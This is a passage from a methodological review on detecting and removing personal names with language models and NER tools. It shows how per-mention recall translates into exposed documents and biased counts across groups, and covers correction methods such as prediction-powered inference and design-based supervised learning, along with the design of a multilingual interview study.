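Uppala compared the Privacy Filter with GPT-4o on six English collections of invented text, and each did better on three. On medical consultations, GPT-4o found 94.9% of the personal information and the filter found 81.8%. The filter did better on more formulaic text, where exact boundaries are easier to predict. Its F1 on people's names ranged from 0.39 on customer-support messages to 0.80 on financial documents. Uppala reports an average of 0.40 for names, but the mean of the five collections listed is about 0.57, so the reported average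 may include other data.

The test most similar to an interview study is in *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026), which used two local models on transcripts from qualitative research. Both found more sensitive details than a human reviewer, and the better one, Phi, found over 91% of them. That figure includes organizational and contextual details as well as names.

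### From missed mentions to exposed documents

A recall of 91% or 97% describes single mentions. The calculation for one name that occurs four times extends to a whole document. If a tool has recall $r$, the document contains $m$ mentions of names and the errors are independent, the chance that no name remains is

$$P(\text{no name left}) = r^m$$

If each document has 12 name mentions, a tool with 97% recall removes all of them from 69% of documents, and a tool with 90% recall does so for 28%. In the Texas study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached about 97% recall on names with the longer prompt. Its recall with the standard prompt was 92.8%, which would remove every name from 41% of documents.

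| Recall per mention | 4 mentions | 12 mentions | 40 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 28% | 1% |
| 97% | 89% | 69% | 30% |
| 99% | 96% | 89% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 96% |

To fully clean 95% of documents with 12 mentions each, a tool would need a recall of about 99.6% if its errors were independent. Real errors cluster on particular names, so the true share of clean documents is usually higher than this calculation gives. The calculation still shows why document-level results look so much worse than recall.

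The police-report study by Walia and colleagues measured this failure directly. A 2022 California law has required prosecutors, since around the start of 2025, to make their first charging decision from reports with names and mentions of race removed. Walia and colleagues built a tool called bc2 for this purpose and compared it with others on 1,067 reports from 88 American jurisdictions. They chose narratives of at least 250 words from reports with no existing redactions, and counted a narrative as a failure if any name remained. The last column, which is not from the study, shows the recall per mention that would produce each failure rate if every narrative had 12 mentions and errors were independent.

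| Tool | Narratives with a name left | Recall that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| bc1, a 2019 tool without local adjustments | 95.5% | 77% |
| Presidio | 71.3% | 90% |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 66.6% | 91% |
| OpenAI's GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 98% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% | 99.0% |
| bc2, revised version | 2.1% | 99.8% |

A tool can thus find about nine in ten names and still miss at least one name in two thirds of the reports. The exact recall depends on how many names the reports contain, and longer reports would imply a higher recall.

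The choice of model explains only part of the differences. bc2 uses an older model (GPT-4.1) than GABRIEL (GPT-5.4), yet it left names in far fewer reports. Walia and colleagues improved bc2 by reading its errors and rewriting its instructions, which cut its failures on names by about four fifths. They measured the improvement on the same reports they had used to find the errors, and they acknowledge that the final figure may be too optimistic.

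GPT-5.5 judged whether names remained, and Walia and colleagues corrected its judgments statistically with a small sample of human labels. They say it tends to flag borderline cases, at least for places and physical descriptions. The comparison may also understate the performance of the Privacy Filter, which is meant for private persons and may have left some police officers' names in place by design.

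OpenAI's own tests found a lower failure rate than this. On short English examples, the filter found 99.4% of personal names when a clue such as "my name is" came immediately before, and 88.5% when the name stood alone. OpenAI does not present the filter as a guarantee of anonymity, and it advises users to test it on their own kind of text and to keep a human reviewer in sensitive settings.

### Unequal exposure of participants

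Differences in recall between groups also lead to larger differences in the share of documents that still contain a name. Suppose a tool finds 97% of the names in interviews with one community and 90% in interviews with another, with 12 mentions in each interview. If errors are independent, at least one name would remain in 31% of the first group's interviews and 72% of the second's, a gap of 41 percentage points compared with 7 in recall.

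A more accurate tool narrows the gap between groups in percentage points but may leave the relative risk almost unchanged. With recalls of 99.5% and 98.5%, names would remain in about 6% and 17% of interviews. Participants in the second group would still be almost three times as likely to have a name left in their transcript, although the average recall for both groups would look excellent.

When errors cluster on particular names, the risk falls more heavily on the people who have them. In the extreme case, a tool either always finds a given name or never does. If each interview then mentioned only one person, however often, names would remain in 3% of the first group's interviews and 10% of the second's. Fewer interviews would contain a missed name than if errors were independent, but the same people would be exposed wherever their names appeared. Interviews also mention relatives, neighbours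 and colleagues, who often have names from the same community as the speaker. A tool that often misses those names can therefore leave several in a single transcript and expose people who never agreed to take part.

OpenAI warns that its Privacy Filter tends to miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions, and initials, and that names rare in the filter's training data may be more likely to go undetected. It gives no figures by group. Uppala's near-zero scores on Persian and Ukrainian names are consistent with this warning, but they come from encyclopedic text about public figures.

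There is less evidence on how language models' name detection varies across groups than on its overall accuracy. Llama's steady recall across five naming traditions is encouraging, but that test combined names with other identifiers. AmBench measures how much a name looks like another word and does not sort names by ethnicity or country.

The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.0 and Gemma 4. None of the studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 as a name detector. AmBench scores rose from one Gemini generation to the next, which suggests that newer models will miss fewer unusual names, but the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 were flat, so this is not certain. The most recent of these tests to compare names by race is Xiao and colleagues' 2023 test of GPT-4.

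## How unequal errors distort research findings

A missed name can expose a participant's identity, and it also removes that person from the study's data. If a tool misses more names from one community than from another, the study undercounts that community. How much this distorts the findings depends on the tool's recall, its false alarms and how the researcher uses the names.

### From recall to a biased count

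Let $N_g$ be the number of times a collection of texts names people from group $g$, $R_g$ the tool's recall for that group, and $F_g$ the number of false alarms it adds to the group's total. The observed count is

$$O_g = R_g N_g + F_g$$

Take 2,000 news articles, 1,000 about each of two communities, which name people from community A 1,000 times and people from community B 1,000 times. The tool's recall is 0.95 for A and 0.75 for B, a gap within the range that audits of names have found. Leaving false alarms aside, the tool finds 950 names from A and 750 from B, so B's share is

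$$\frac{750}{950 + 750} = 44.1\%$$

instead of 50%. With 100 times as many articles, the tool would find 95,000 and 75,000 names, and the share would still be 44.1%. Only the confidence interval would change. It runs from 41.8% to 46.5% for the original collection and from 43.9% to 44.4% for the larger one, so the extra data make the wrong answer look more precise.

Dividing one count by the other shows why:

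$$\frac{O_B}{O_A} = \frac{R_B}{R_A} \times \frac{N_B}{N_A}$$

The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two recalls (here 0.79), not on the size of the collection. If recall were 0.75 for both communities, the tool would miss 500 names instead of 300, but it would find 750 from each, so the share would be correct. For this comparison, a less accurate tool with equal errors is better than a more accurate one with unequal errors.

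Even when a tool has equal recall for two groups, false alarms can distort their shares of the names counted, because the number of false alarms does not depend on how many true names a group has. Suppose the texts name one group 1,000 times and another 200 times, recall is 0.8 for both, and the tool adds 100 false alarms to each. The tool then counts 900 and 260 names, so the smaller group's share rises from 16.7% to 22.4%.

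False alarms can also reverse the conclusion a researcher would draw from recall alone. *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies* (He, Moldenhauer and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule-based program on the notes of White and Black American veterans with blood cancers. The program extracts medical terms instead of names, but the same formula applies. Its recall for diagnoses was 0.93 in White patients' notes and 0.85 in Black patients' notes, which suggests that it undercounts diagnoses for Black patients. But its precision was 0.70 and 0.60 respectively. Dividing recall by precision gives the program's count relative to the true one, which is 1.33 for White patients and 1.42 for Black patients. The program therefore overcounts diagnoses in both groups, and by more for Black patients.

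The recall gap was reversed for mentions of alcohol, drugs and tobacco. The last two rows below apply the formula to the published figures.

| Mentions of substance use | White patients (89 notes) | Black patients (106 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| True mentions per note | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| Mentions per note that the program would count | 1.10 | 1.61 |

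The true gap between the groups is 0.23 mentions per note, but the program would report 0.51, so a study of substance use based on its output would more than double the difference. The test sets are small, and He and colleagues chose some of the notes by keyword, so the figures do not measure how often either group's notes mention substance use in general.

### Comparisons over time

A tool with unequal recall across languages can create a false trend when the mix of languages changes. Suppose every article in an archive contains ten names, and the share of articles in language B rises from 10% to 40% over a decade. With recall of 0.95 for language A and 0.75 for B, the average number of names found per article falls from 9.3 to 8.7. The archive would seem to contain 6% fewer names, although only the language mix changed. Switching to a newer tool halfway through the period causes a similar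 problem, because a rise in recall looks like a rise in names.

If the recall gap and the mix of texts both stay constant, a measured trend is more reliable than the measured level. For example, the Gender Gap Tracker (Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues, 2021) downloads articles from seven English-language Canadian news sites every day, extracts the quotations, identifies the speakers and predicts their gender from their names. From October 2018 to September 2020, 29% of the people quoted were women and 71% were men. (The paper's abstract gives the ratio of men to women as about three to one, but these averages give 2.4.) The women's share rose from 27% in the first month to 31% in the last.

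Torabi Asr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify their tools' bias towards traditional white Western names. Under the count formula, the observed odds that a quoted person is a woman equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the system's recall for women to its recall for men. If women were actually 50% of the people quoted, the system would have to find them only 41% as often as men to report 29%. No audit of names by gender described so far found a gap close to that size. A hand count by the project's partner, Informed Opinions, also found 29% in Canadian media in late 2015. For bias alone to explain the rise from 27% to 31%, the recall ratio would have to have increased by about a fifth in two years. Torabi Asr and colleagues attribute part of the rise to quotations from public health officers, many of them women, during the pandemic.

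These checks cover gender only. A finding about how often the same outlets quote Vietnamese or Nigerian Canadians would be much less reliable, since recall differs more by the origin of a name than by gender. These errors also carry over into studies that reuse the data. *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News* (2026) models the share of women's quotations over time using about 3.5 million of the Tracker's articles, and its estimates depend on how the Tracker identifies speakers and their gender.

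### Regressions

Many studies put the extracted names into a regression, for example to test whether articles about one community name fewer people than articles about another. Write the tool's value for each article as $\hat{Y} = Y + e$, where $Y$ is the true number of names and $e$ is the error. If the regression compares community B with community A, the estimated difference is on average

$$\hat\beta = \beta + \big(\mathrm{E}[e \mid B] - \mathrm{E}[e \mid A]\big)$$

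where $\beta$ is the true difference. In the running example, the articles contain one name each on average, so $\beta$ is 0. The tool misses 0.05 names per article about A and 0.25 per article about B, which gives an estimate of −0.20. This is statistically significant with 1,000 articles per community and would become more so with more data. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states the general condition that prediction errors must average zero for every combination of the predictors. For the slopes alone, a weaker condition is enough, because an error with the same average everywhere changes only the intercept.

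Errors that differ between groups in this way are called differential. Equal recall avoids the false difference but can still shrink a real one. If articles about A contain two names on average, articles about B contain one, and recall is 0.75 for both, the estimated difference is 0.75 instead of 1. The estimated ratio is still two to one, so a model of ratios, such as a regression that models the logarithm of the expected count, is safer.

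When the extracted variable is a predictor, unequal recall can create a false association. Suppose a health study has equal numbers of interviews in two languages, and half the speakers of each language name a clinic. Whether or not they name a clinic, 70% of the speakers of language A and 30% of the speakers of language B report good health. The tool detects 95% of the interviews that name a clinic in A and 75% in B. Among the interviews where it finds a clinic, 52% of speakers report good health, compared with 48% of the others. Naming a clinic now seems to go with better health because the tool wrongly puts more speakers of B than of A in the "no clinic" group. Adding language to the regression removes this error, but not one caused by differences in recall within a language, such as between dialects.

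Highly accurate labels can still distort research findings. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), automatic labels were right 90% of the time, but the 95% confidence intervals of a regression that used them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Missed names in later steps

Finding names is usually the first of several automatic steps, and each later step processes only the names that reach it. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 names from each community in two more steps, using invented success rates.

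| Step | A: success rate | A: names left | B: success rate | B: names left | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the name | 95% | 950 | 75% | 750 | 44.1% |
| Link it to a known person | 90% | 855 | 80% | 600 | 41.2% |
| Assign a gender | 95% | 812 | 70% | 420 | 34.1% |

No step has a success rate below 70%, but B's share of the final data is 34% instead of 50%.

Geoparsing programs find place names in text and assign them coordinates. *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* (2018) gives the example of a report that mentions Springfield and Maine, where the program must work out that Springfield is the small town in Maine. Researchers use these programs to map disease outbreaks and disasters, so if a program misses a region's place names, the map shows little happening there.

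Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Geoparsing*, measured recall separately for each place in 2,122 tweets. They tested spaCy's large English model and NeuroTPR, a neural network built for social media. For both tools, more than half the places had a recall between 0 and 0.1. Many places probably occur only once or twice in so few tweets, so their individual scores mean little, and the regional clusters are stronger evidence. spaCy's clusters of high recall were mostly in the United States, the United Kingdom and Malaysia, while its clusters of low recall included parts of South America near the equator, Bahrain, Qatar and India. Clusters of low recall also appeared within the United States and the United Kingdom, so a single score per country would hide some variation.

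Published scores for locating place names can hide failures to recognize them. When Liu and colleagues measured how far programs put places from their true location, they counted only names that the program recognized and that were listed in GeoNames, a database of places, so missing a town did not lower a program's score. The Edinburgh Geoparser, one of the two programs tested, could not place five of the ten most ambiguous names, either because it missed them or because it found no coordinates. Programs also tend to choose the most populous place with a given name, which puts smaller places at a further disadvantage.

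In historical research, some of the losses long predate software. Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022), in *Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition*, studied about 10,000 wills of the Dutch East India Company, most from the 18th century. The index of names that archivists compiled in the 19th century lists only the European men who made the wills. It leaves out their wives, even where a couple made a will together, and everyone else in the documents, including the enslaved people whom the wills freed or passed on as property.

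Software can add many of these people, but it does some steps better than others. First, a program has to read the handwriting, and about 5% of the characters it produces are wrong. If those errors were independent, only 58% of ten-letter names would be entirely correct. Next, a recognizer has to find the mentions of people, places and organizations. The best models that Luthra and colleagues trained had a recall of 0.56 to 0.59, even when any overlap counted as correct. With precision around 0.7, they would undercount these entities by 14 to 23%.

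A perfect name recognizer would still miss many of the enslaved people in these wills, because the notaries often described them only as "slave" or "serf". Luthra and colleagues therefore labelled mentions of people with or without names, and recorded their gender and legal status where the text gave it. An incomplete search is still better than an index that omits these people, as long as nobody treats the results as a complete count.

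News studies often infer gender from the names a tool has extracted. In *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023), software that infers gender from first names gave no result for 36.8% of the speakers. The researchers took the 25 most mentioned of these people at each news outlet and labelled by hand those they recognized. Afterwards, 26.4% of the extracted sentences still contained nobody with an identifiable gender. Because the manual step covered only the most mentioned people, those who remained unlabelled were mainly people whom journalists mentioned rarely. The study's finding that women made up 24% of expert mentions therefore depends partly on whose names the software could classify.

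### Inferring ethnicity from names

Some researchers give the extracted names to a name-ethnicity classifier, which estimates the ethnic group each name most likely belongs to. This is a separate task from NER, which finds the names in the text. Either can work well when the other fails, and a study that uses both can contain errors from both.

Hafner, Peifer and Hafner (2023), in *Equal accuracy for Andrew and Abubakar*, compared the recall of three name-based ethnicity classifiers by ethnicity, gender and age. The recall of EthnicityEstimator, trained on the British census, varied greatly between ethnic groups but was fairly balanced by gender and age. NamePrism, trained on Twitter names, and Ethnicolr, trained on Wikipedia names, were more balanced by ethnicity but less balanced by gender and age. The researchers attribute these differences to naming customs and to the names in the training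 data. They advise using classifiers only to describe large groups and never to label individuals.

When researchers use a classifier's output as a predictor in a regression, its errors become errors in that predictor. *Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities Across Name-inferred Ethnicities* (2020) examined 223,587 news stories about scientific papers and inferred the ethnicity of the papers' authors from their names. If the classifier places some authors in the wrong group, the groups become mixed and the measured gap between them usually shrinks. The study took its list of authors from the papers' records instead of the news text, so authors whom journalists left out were still in the data, recorded as not mentioned. Researchers who have such a list don't need to rely on NER to find out who is missing.

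### Correcting for known error rates

A researcher who knows the tool's recall $R_g$ and precision $P_g$ for each group can solve the count formula for the true count:

$$\hat{N}_g = \frac{O_g - F_g}{R_g} = \frac{P_g\,O_g}{R_g}$$

In the running example, dividing each community's count by its own recall (950/0.95 and 750/0.75) gives 1,000 for both, which returns B's share to 50%. The correction works only if recall is measured separately for each community. Dividing both counts by the pooled recall of 0.85 gives 1,118 and 882, which leaves B's share at 44.1%.

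Researchers estimate recall from a validation sample, a random set of the study's own texts that people have labelled. If the sample contains 100 names from each community and the tool finds 95 from one and 75 from the other, the corrected share is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 54%.

The method assumes that recall is the same for every name within a group. If the tool misses more names in interviews with older speakers of language B, a single recall rate for B corrects the total but not a comparison by age. Egami and colleagues add that such adjustments do not generally give valid confidence intervals in a regression unless the researcher makes strong further assumptions about the errors.

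### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimates the tool's average error per document and subtracts it. For an average, such as the number of names per article, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta^{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

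The first term is the tool's average over the $N$ articles that nobody has labelled. The second is its average error on the $n$ articles that people have labelled, where $f(X_i)$ is the tool's count and $Y_i$ is the human count. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta^{PP} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the tool's errors and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its counts.

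Suppose people label 100 of the 1,000 articles about community B. The tool finds 0.75 names per article in the other 900. In the labelled articles, it finds 0.75 names per article and people find 1.00, so its average error is −0.25. The corrected estimate is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1.00 names per article. If names occur independently, the variance is about 0.25 for the tool's error and 0.75 for its count. The margin of error is then 0.11, compared with 0.20 using the labelled articles alone. The table applies the same steps to both communities.

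| Method | Names per article, A | Names per article, B | B's share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, all articles | 0.95 | 0.75 | 44% (42–46%) |
| Human labels alone, 100 articles each | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% (43–57%) |
| PPI, both combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% (47–53%) |

Human labels alone give an unbiased estimate, but its confidence interval is too wide to rule out the tool's wrong answer of 44%, while the PPI interval does rule it out. PPI also handles false alarms without an extra step, because the tool's error in each article includes both missed and invented names.

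PPI makes no assumption about how the tool works, but it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled documents come from the same population and that the tool was not trained on the labelled ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of difference between the two sets. With a poor tool, the original method could give a wider interval than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) reduces that risk with a weight, chosen automatically from the data, that moves the estimate towards the one from human labels alone when the tool's predictions help little.

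### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), from Egami and colleagues, corrects the value for every document and then runs the regression on the corrected values. Each document gets a pseudo-outcome:

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g(Q_i, X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\big(Y_i - \hat g(Q_i, X_i)\big)$$

Here $Q_i$ is the tool's output and $X_i$ holds the other variables, such as community or year. The model $\hat g$ predicts the human count from $Q_i$ and $X_i$, and is trained on labelled documents other than document $i$. $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the document and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the researcher selected it for labelling.

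If the tool found one name in an article about community B, and it misses 0.25 names per article on average, $\hat g$ is 1.25. If nobody labelled the article, its pseudo-outcome is also 1.25. If the researcher selected it for labelling with probability 0.1 and people found two names, its pseudo-outcome is 1.25 + 10 × 0.75 = 8.75. If they found only one, it is 1.25 − 10 × 0.25 = −1.25. The correction is multiplied by ten because each labelled article stands in for ten, so a single pseudo-outcome can be far from any real count, but the errors cancel in the average. In this simple case, the average of the pseudo-outcomes is almost exactly the PPI estimate of 1.00, and a regression on community would correctly show no difference between A and B.

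The correction holds even if $\hat g$ is a bad model, though the interval will be wider. It requires the researcher to know each document's probability of being selected for human labeling, and none of these probabilities can be zero. The probabilities can differ, so a researcher can label more documents in the language where the tool is weakest. Egami and colleagues also assume that the human labels are correct and that all the documents are available from the start.

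Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which uses a sample of human labels to correct estimates based on a model's labels, was tested on 18 datasets. In one, a language model judged whether 500 texts contained misinformation and was right 77.6% of the time. The share of misinformation estimated from its labels was off by 9.0 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value in only 0.6% of repetitions. With 100 human labels, DSL removed the bias, and its interval contained the true value 96.2% of the time.

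The 2023 version corrected only outcomes. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), the R package `dsl` can now correct predictors too, and the Python package `ppi_py` provides PPI and several extensions.

These methods correct averages and coefficients but don't recover missed names, so a map, a network of correspondents or a de-identified transcript still has the same errors.

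### Why a correction does not carry over to another language

Suppose the researcher can afford labels only for community A and uses them to correct both communities' counts. The tool's average error for A is −0.05, so the PPI estimate for B becomes 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80 names per article, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.87 that excludes the true value of 1.00. B's share is now 44.4%, almost as wrong as before, but it would be reported as a corrected result. Dividing both counts by A's recall of 0.95 would leave B's share at its uncorrected value. DSL rules out this design because every document from B has zero probability of being selected for labeling.

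Labelling a random sample drawn from both communities and applying the average error to each is only slightly better, giving 1.10 for A, 0.90 for B and a share of 45%. The correct approach is to estimate the error separately for each community, or to run the regression version of PPI or DSL with community as a predictor.

Likewise, within one language, researchers cannot infer a tool's recall on interviews from its recall on news, so they cannot use labels from a public news dataset to correct an interview study. Good average performance across languages does not solve the problem either. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026), which compares well-being indicators drawn from tweets with national surveys, warns that its country rankings may partly reflect how well the classifier works in each language.

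Each language therefore needs its own human labels, which researchers often lack. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) points out that many researchers turn to language models because getting good human annotation in several languages is difficult.

### Tests on labels from language models

Since 2025, several studies have tested these corrections on text labelled by language models. Most used classification tasks, in which a model assigns a category to a whole text, so their results apply to NER only by analogy.

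The largest study of how model labeling errors affect research findings is *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). It used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with those labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models did so for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest for results near the significance threshold, and changes to the prompt explained little of that risk.

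Corrections brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This may be because the tool understates its margin of error, and small effects no longer reach significance once the margin is corrected. In the running example, the margin for community B grows from about 0.05 names per article to 0.11. With just 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend using only human labels when a false discovery would be the worst outcome.

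Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues are more favourable to the corrections in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025). They measured how close each estimate came to the one based on expert labels for every document, not whether it crossed a significance threshold. On average, both PPI and DSL came closer than a small set of expert labels alone, and DSL did better than PPI. But on one of the four datasets DSL did worse than the expert labels alone, and they could not find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. The texts were short and all in English or German, so a study of five languages that plans for 200 labels in each would be relying on a threshold the paper tested in only two languages.

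The quality of the human labels matters as well, since annotators often disagree about names, especially in conversation. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend DSL to the common arrangement in which ordinary annotators label a sample and an expert reviews part of it. The pseudo-outcome gains a third term:

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g(B_i) + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\big[\hat\mu(Z_i) - \hat g(B_i)\big] + \frac{R_i V_i}{\pi_i \rho_i}\big[A_i - \hat\mu(Z_i)\big]$$

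$B_i$ holds the tool's output and the other variables, and $Z_i$ adds the annotators' labels. The model $\hat\mu$ predicts the expert's decision from $Z_i$. $V_i$ is 1 if the expert reviewed the document, $\rho_i$ is the probability of that review, and $A_i$ is the expert's decision. The second term corrects the tool's output with the annotators' labels, and the third corrects those labels with the expert's decisions. In simulations and on Wikipedia comments, the intervals had the right coverage, and the typical error was 10 to 17% lower than with the expert's decisions alone, provided the annotators' labels were informative. The expert must review some documents on which the annotators agree, because they can agree and be wrong.

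Keeping the model's full probabilities also helps. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that reducing them to the single most likely label can make the corrected regression less precise.

Among applications of DSL, the police-report study by Walia and colleagues is the closest to name recognition. They needed this statistical correction for GPT-5.5's judgments because the model that removed the names and the model that checked for any left might miss the same ones. Their human labels came from American reports in one language, so a team checking redacted interviews in Hausa or Tamil would need its own labels.

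## Designing a study across languages and groups

In an invented study of health care in an American city, researchers record 60 interviews in each of four languages: English, Spanish, Tigrinya (a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia) and Hmong (a language of southern China and South-East Asia that refugees brought to the United States). An average transcript has 8,000 words and 40 name mentions, so each language has 480,000 words and about 2,400 name mentions. The researchers want to compare which clinics and organizations each community talks about, then remove the names and share the transcripts with other scholars. They can still make the comparison if some names are missed, as long as they know how many are missed in each language. Knowing the error rate doesn't make the transcripts safe to share, because the missed names are still readable.

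### Languages, scripts and naming customs

The researchers should describe the four languages before looking at any software, because the description rules out some tools at once.

| | English | Spanish | Tigrinya | Hmong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Latin | Latin | Ge'ez | Latin |
| Capital letters | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual full name | Given name, surname | Given name, often two surnames | Given name, father's given name | Given name, clan name |
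| In XLM-R's pretraining text | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Labelled data for NER | Plentiful | Plentiful | Two datasets, mostly news | None in OpenNER, Universal NER or FiNERweb |

Tigrinya has a script of 249 characters with no capitals, and its grammar attaches prefixes and suffixes to words (Gaim and Park, 2025, *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya*). Many Tigrinya names are also ordinary words, such as Selam ("peace") and Tesfay ("my hope"), and nothing in the spelling marks them as names. A woman called Selam Tesfay has her father's given name as her second name, so a program that links relatives by surname or guesses gender from the last word will make errors.

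Hmong uses Latin letters, but the last consonant of a syllable usually marks its tone. *SITA* (Xu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "liab" and "lias", which differ only in tone. American records usually spell clan names differently from Hmong text, with Vaj becoming Vang, Xyooj becoming Xiong and Hawj becoming Her. The same person can therefore appear as Vaj in one transcript and Vang in another, and a lower-case "her" may be a surname. Most Hmong people share a small number of clan names, so given names are more identifying than surnames, and a tool that masks only surnames does very little to protect privacy.

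Grouping participants by interview language hides the most variety among those interviewed in English. Many of them will have Hmong, Eritrean or Mexican names, which recognizers often miss more than common American ones. The researchers should record each participant's community as well as the interview language, and check accuracy by both.

### From recording to transcript

A recognizer can find names in speech only if transcription preserves them. The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Names make up so few of the words that errors on them barely change this rate. In the dictation tests of *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), names were 183 of 10,776 English words. The system with the largest gap wrote names correctly 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, which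 added only about 0.2 percentage points to its overall error rate. Much of the gap came from whispered messages and recordings with a fan running. On quiet recordings, no system did clearly worse on names.

The gap is much larger for African names in African-accented English. In *AfriNames*, Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) tested transcription systems on English sentences that crowd workers, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, had read aloud. The table shows word error rates in percent.

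| System | Sentences without names | Sentences with any name | Sentences with African names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, large | 18.7 | 30.0 | 41.2 |
| Whisper, medium | 20.6 | 35.2 | 48.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 27.3 | 40.2 | 50.9 |
| Amazon | 27.9 | 42.6 | 55.6 |
| Google | 46.4 | 60.3 | 70.0 |
| Whisper, medium, fine-tuned on the project's recordings | 17.2 | 19.8 | 10.8 |

In one test sentence, Amazon's system transcribed the Igbo names Ifeadigo and Chiamaka as "if you did good" and "she america", while Whisper transcribed them as "ifeardigun" and "shiamaka". Nobody can recover Chiamaka from "she america" without the recording, so a count of names in the transcript would miss her. Anyone who knows Chiamaka would still recognize her name in "shiamaka", but a named-entity recognizer may miss it because of the spelling.

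The last row may overstate how well fine-tuning solves the problem. The project built 28,000 of its sentences by putting different names into 140 templates, and the fine-tuned model did better on sentences with African names than on sentences with none, probably because it had learned some of the wording around the names. When Olatunji and colleagues compared only the names, letter by letter, fine-tuning lowered the error rate of Whisper's medium model from 91% to 70%. An automatic recognizer picked out the names in the transcripts, so some of the remaining errors may be names that it missed rather than names that Whisper misspelled.

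Later tests do not suggest that the problem has gone away. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), most systems had a word error rate above 40% on a set of recordings with African names. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested spontaneous speech in 20 African languages, including Amharic but not its relative Tigrinya. On Amharic, the two best systems got about a quarter of the words wrong (24.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 25.3% for Sahara-v2, which the researchers' own company makes). The benchmark's "entity error rate" covers every word in a sentence that contains a name, so it does not show how often the name itself was right.

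Gaim and Park found only prototype speech recognition systems for Tigrinya in 2025. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) has since presented open models for more than 1,600 languages, which are worth trying on a few recordings. Xu and colleagues found that ready-made multilingual speech models handled Hmong tones poorly. The researchers in the invented study would do best to have people transcribe the Tigrinya and Hmong interviews, and to use software with human correction for the English and Spanish ones.

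Human transcribers also misspell unfamiliar names. *asr_eval* (2026) advises annotators who don't know a spelling to mark the word as uncertain instead of guessing. More simply, the interviewer can write down the names after each interview and check the spellings with the participant. Transcribers can then work from that list, and whoever removes the names from the transcripts can check against it. The researchers have to store the list as carefully as the recordings and destroy it afterwards.

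Losses in transcription and recognition multiply, as in any chain of automatic steps. A recognizer that finds 80% of the names in transcripts that preserve 90% of them has a recall of 72% against the recording. Abdjul, Lestari and colleagues, in *Indonesian Speech Content De-Identification in Low Resource Transcripts*, measured something close to this. Their transcription software had a word error rate of only 5%, yet the recall of their basic system was 0.83 on transcripts and 0.69 on audio. (They scored the two with different rules, so not all of the drop comes from transcription.)

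### Four routes to the names

For each language, the researchers can use a model trained on that language, translate the transcripts into English and run an English tool, prompt a large language model, or have people mark the names.

| Route | English | Spanish | Tigrinya | Hmong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-language model | Ready-made | Ready-made | Available for news, needs testing on interviews | Nothing to train it on |
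| Translation into English | Not needed | Adds errors for no gain | May translate names as words | May translate or respell names |
| Prompted language model | Useful second detector | Useful second detector | Test before use | Test before use |
| Human annotation | Sample only | Sample only | Sample, and more if recall is low | Everything |

A model pretrained on the language under study can recognize names accurately. For Tigrinya, Gaim and Park report an F1 of 90.18 with encoders pretrained on the language and fine-tuned on TiNC24, a dataset of 13,000 sentences. They also report that TiNC24 contains 200,000 entities, but that is about 15 per sentence, so the count probably includes words that are not names. The text is mostly news, so accuracy on interviews will probably be lower.

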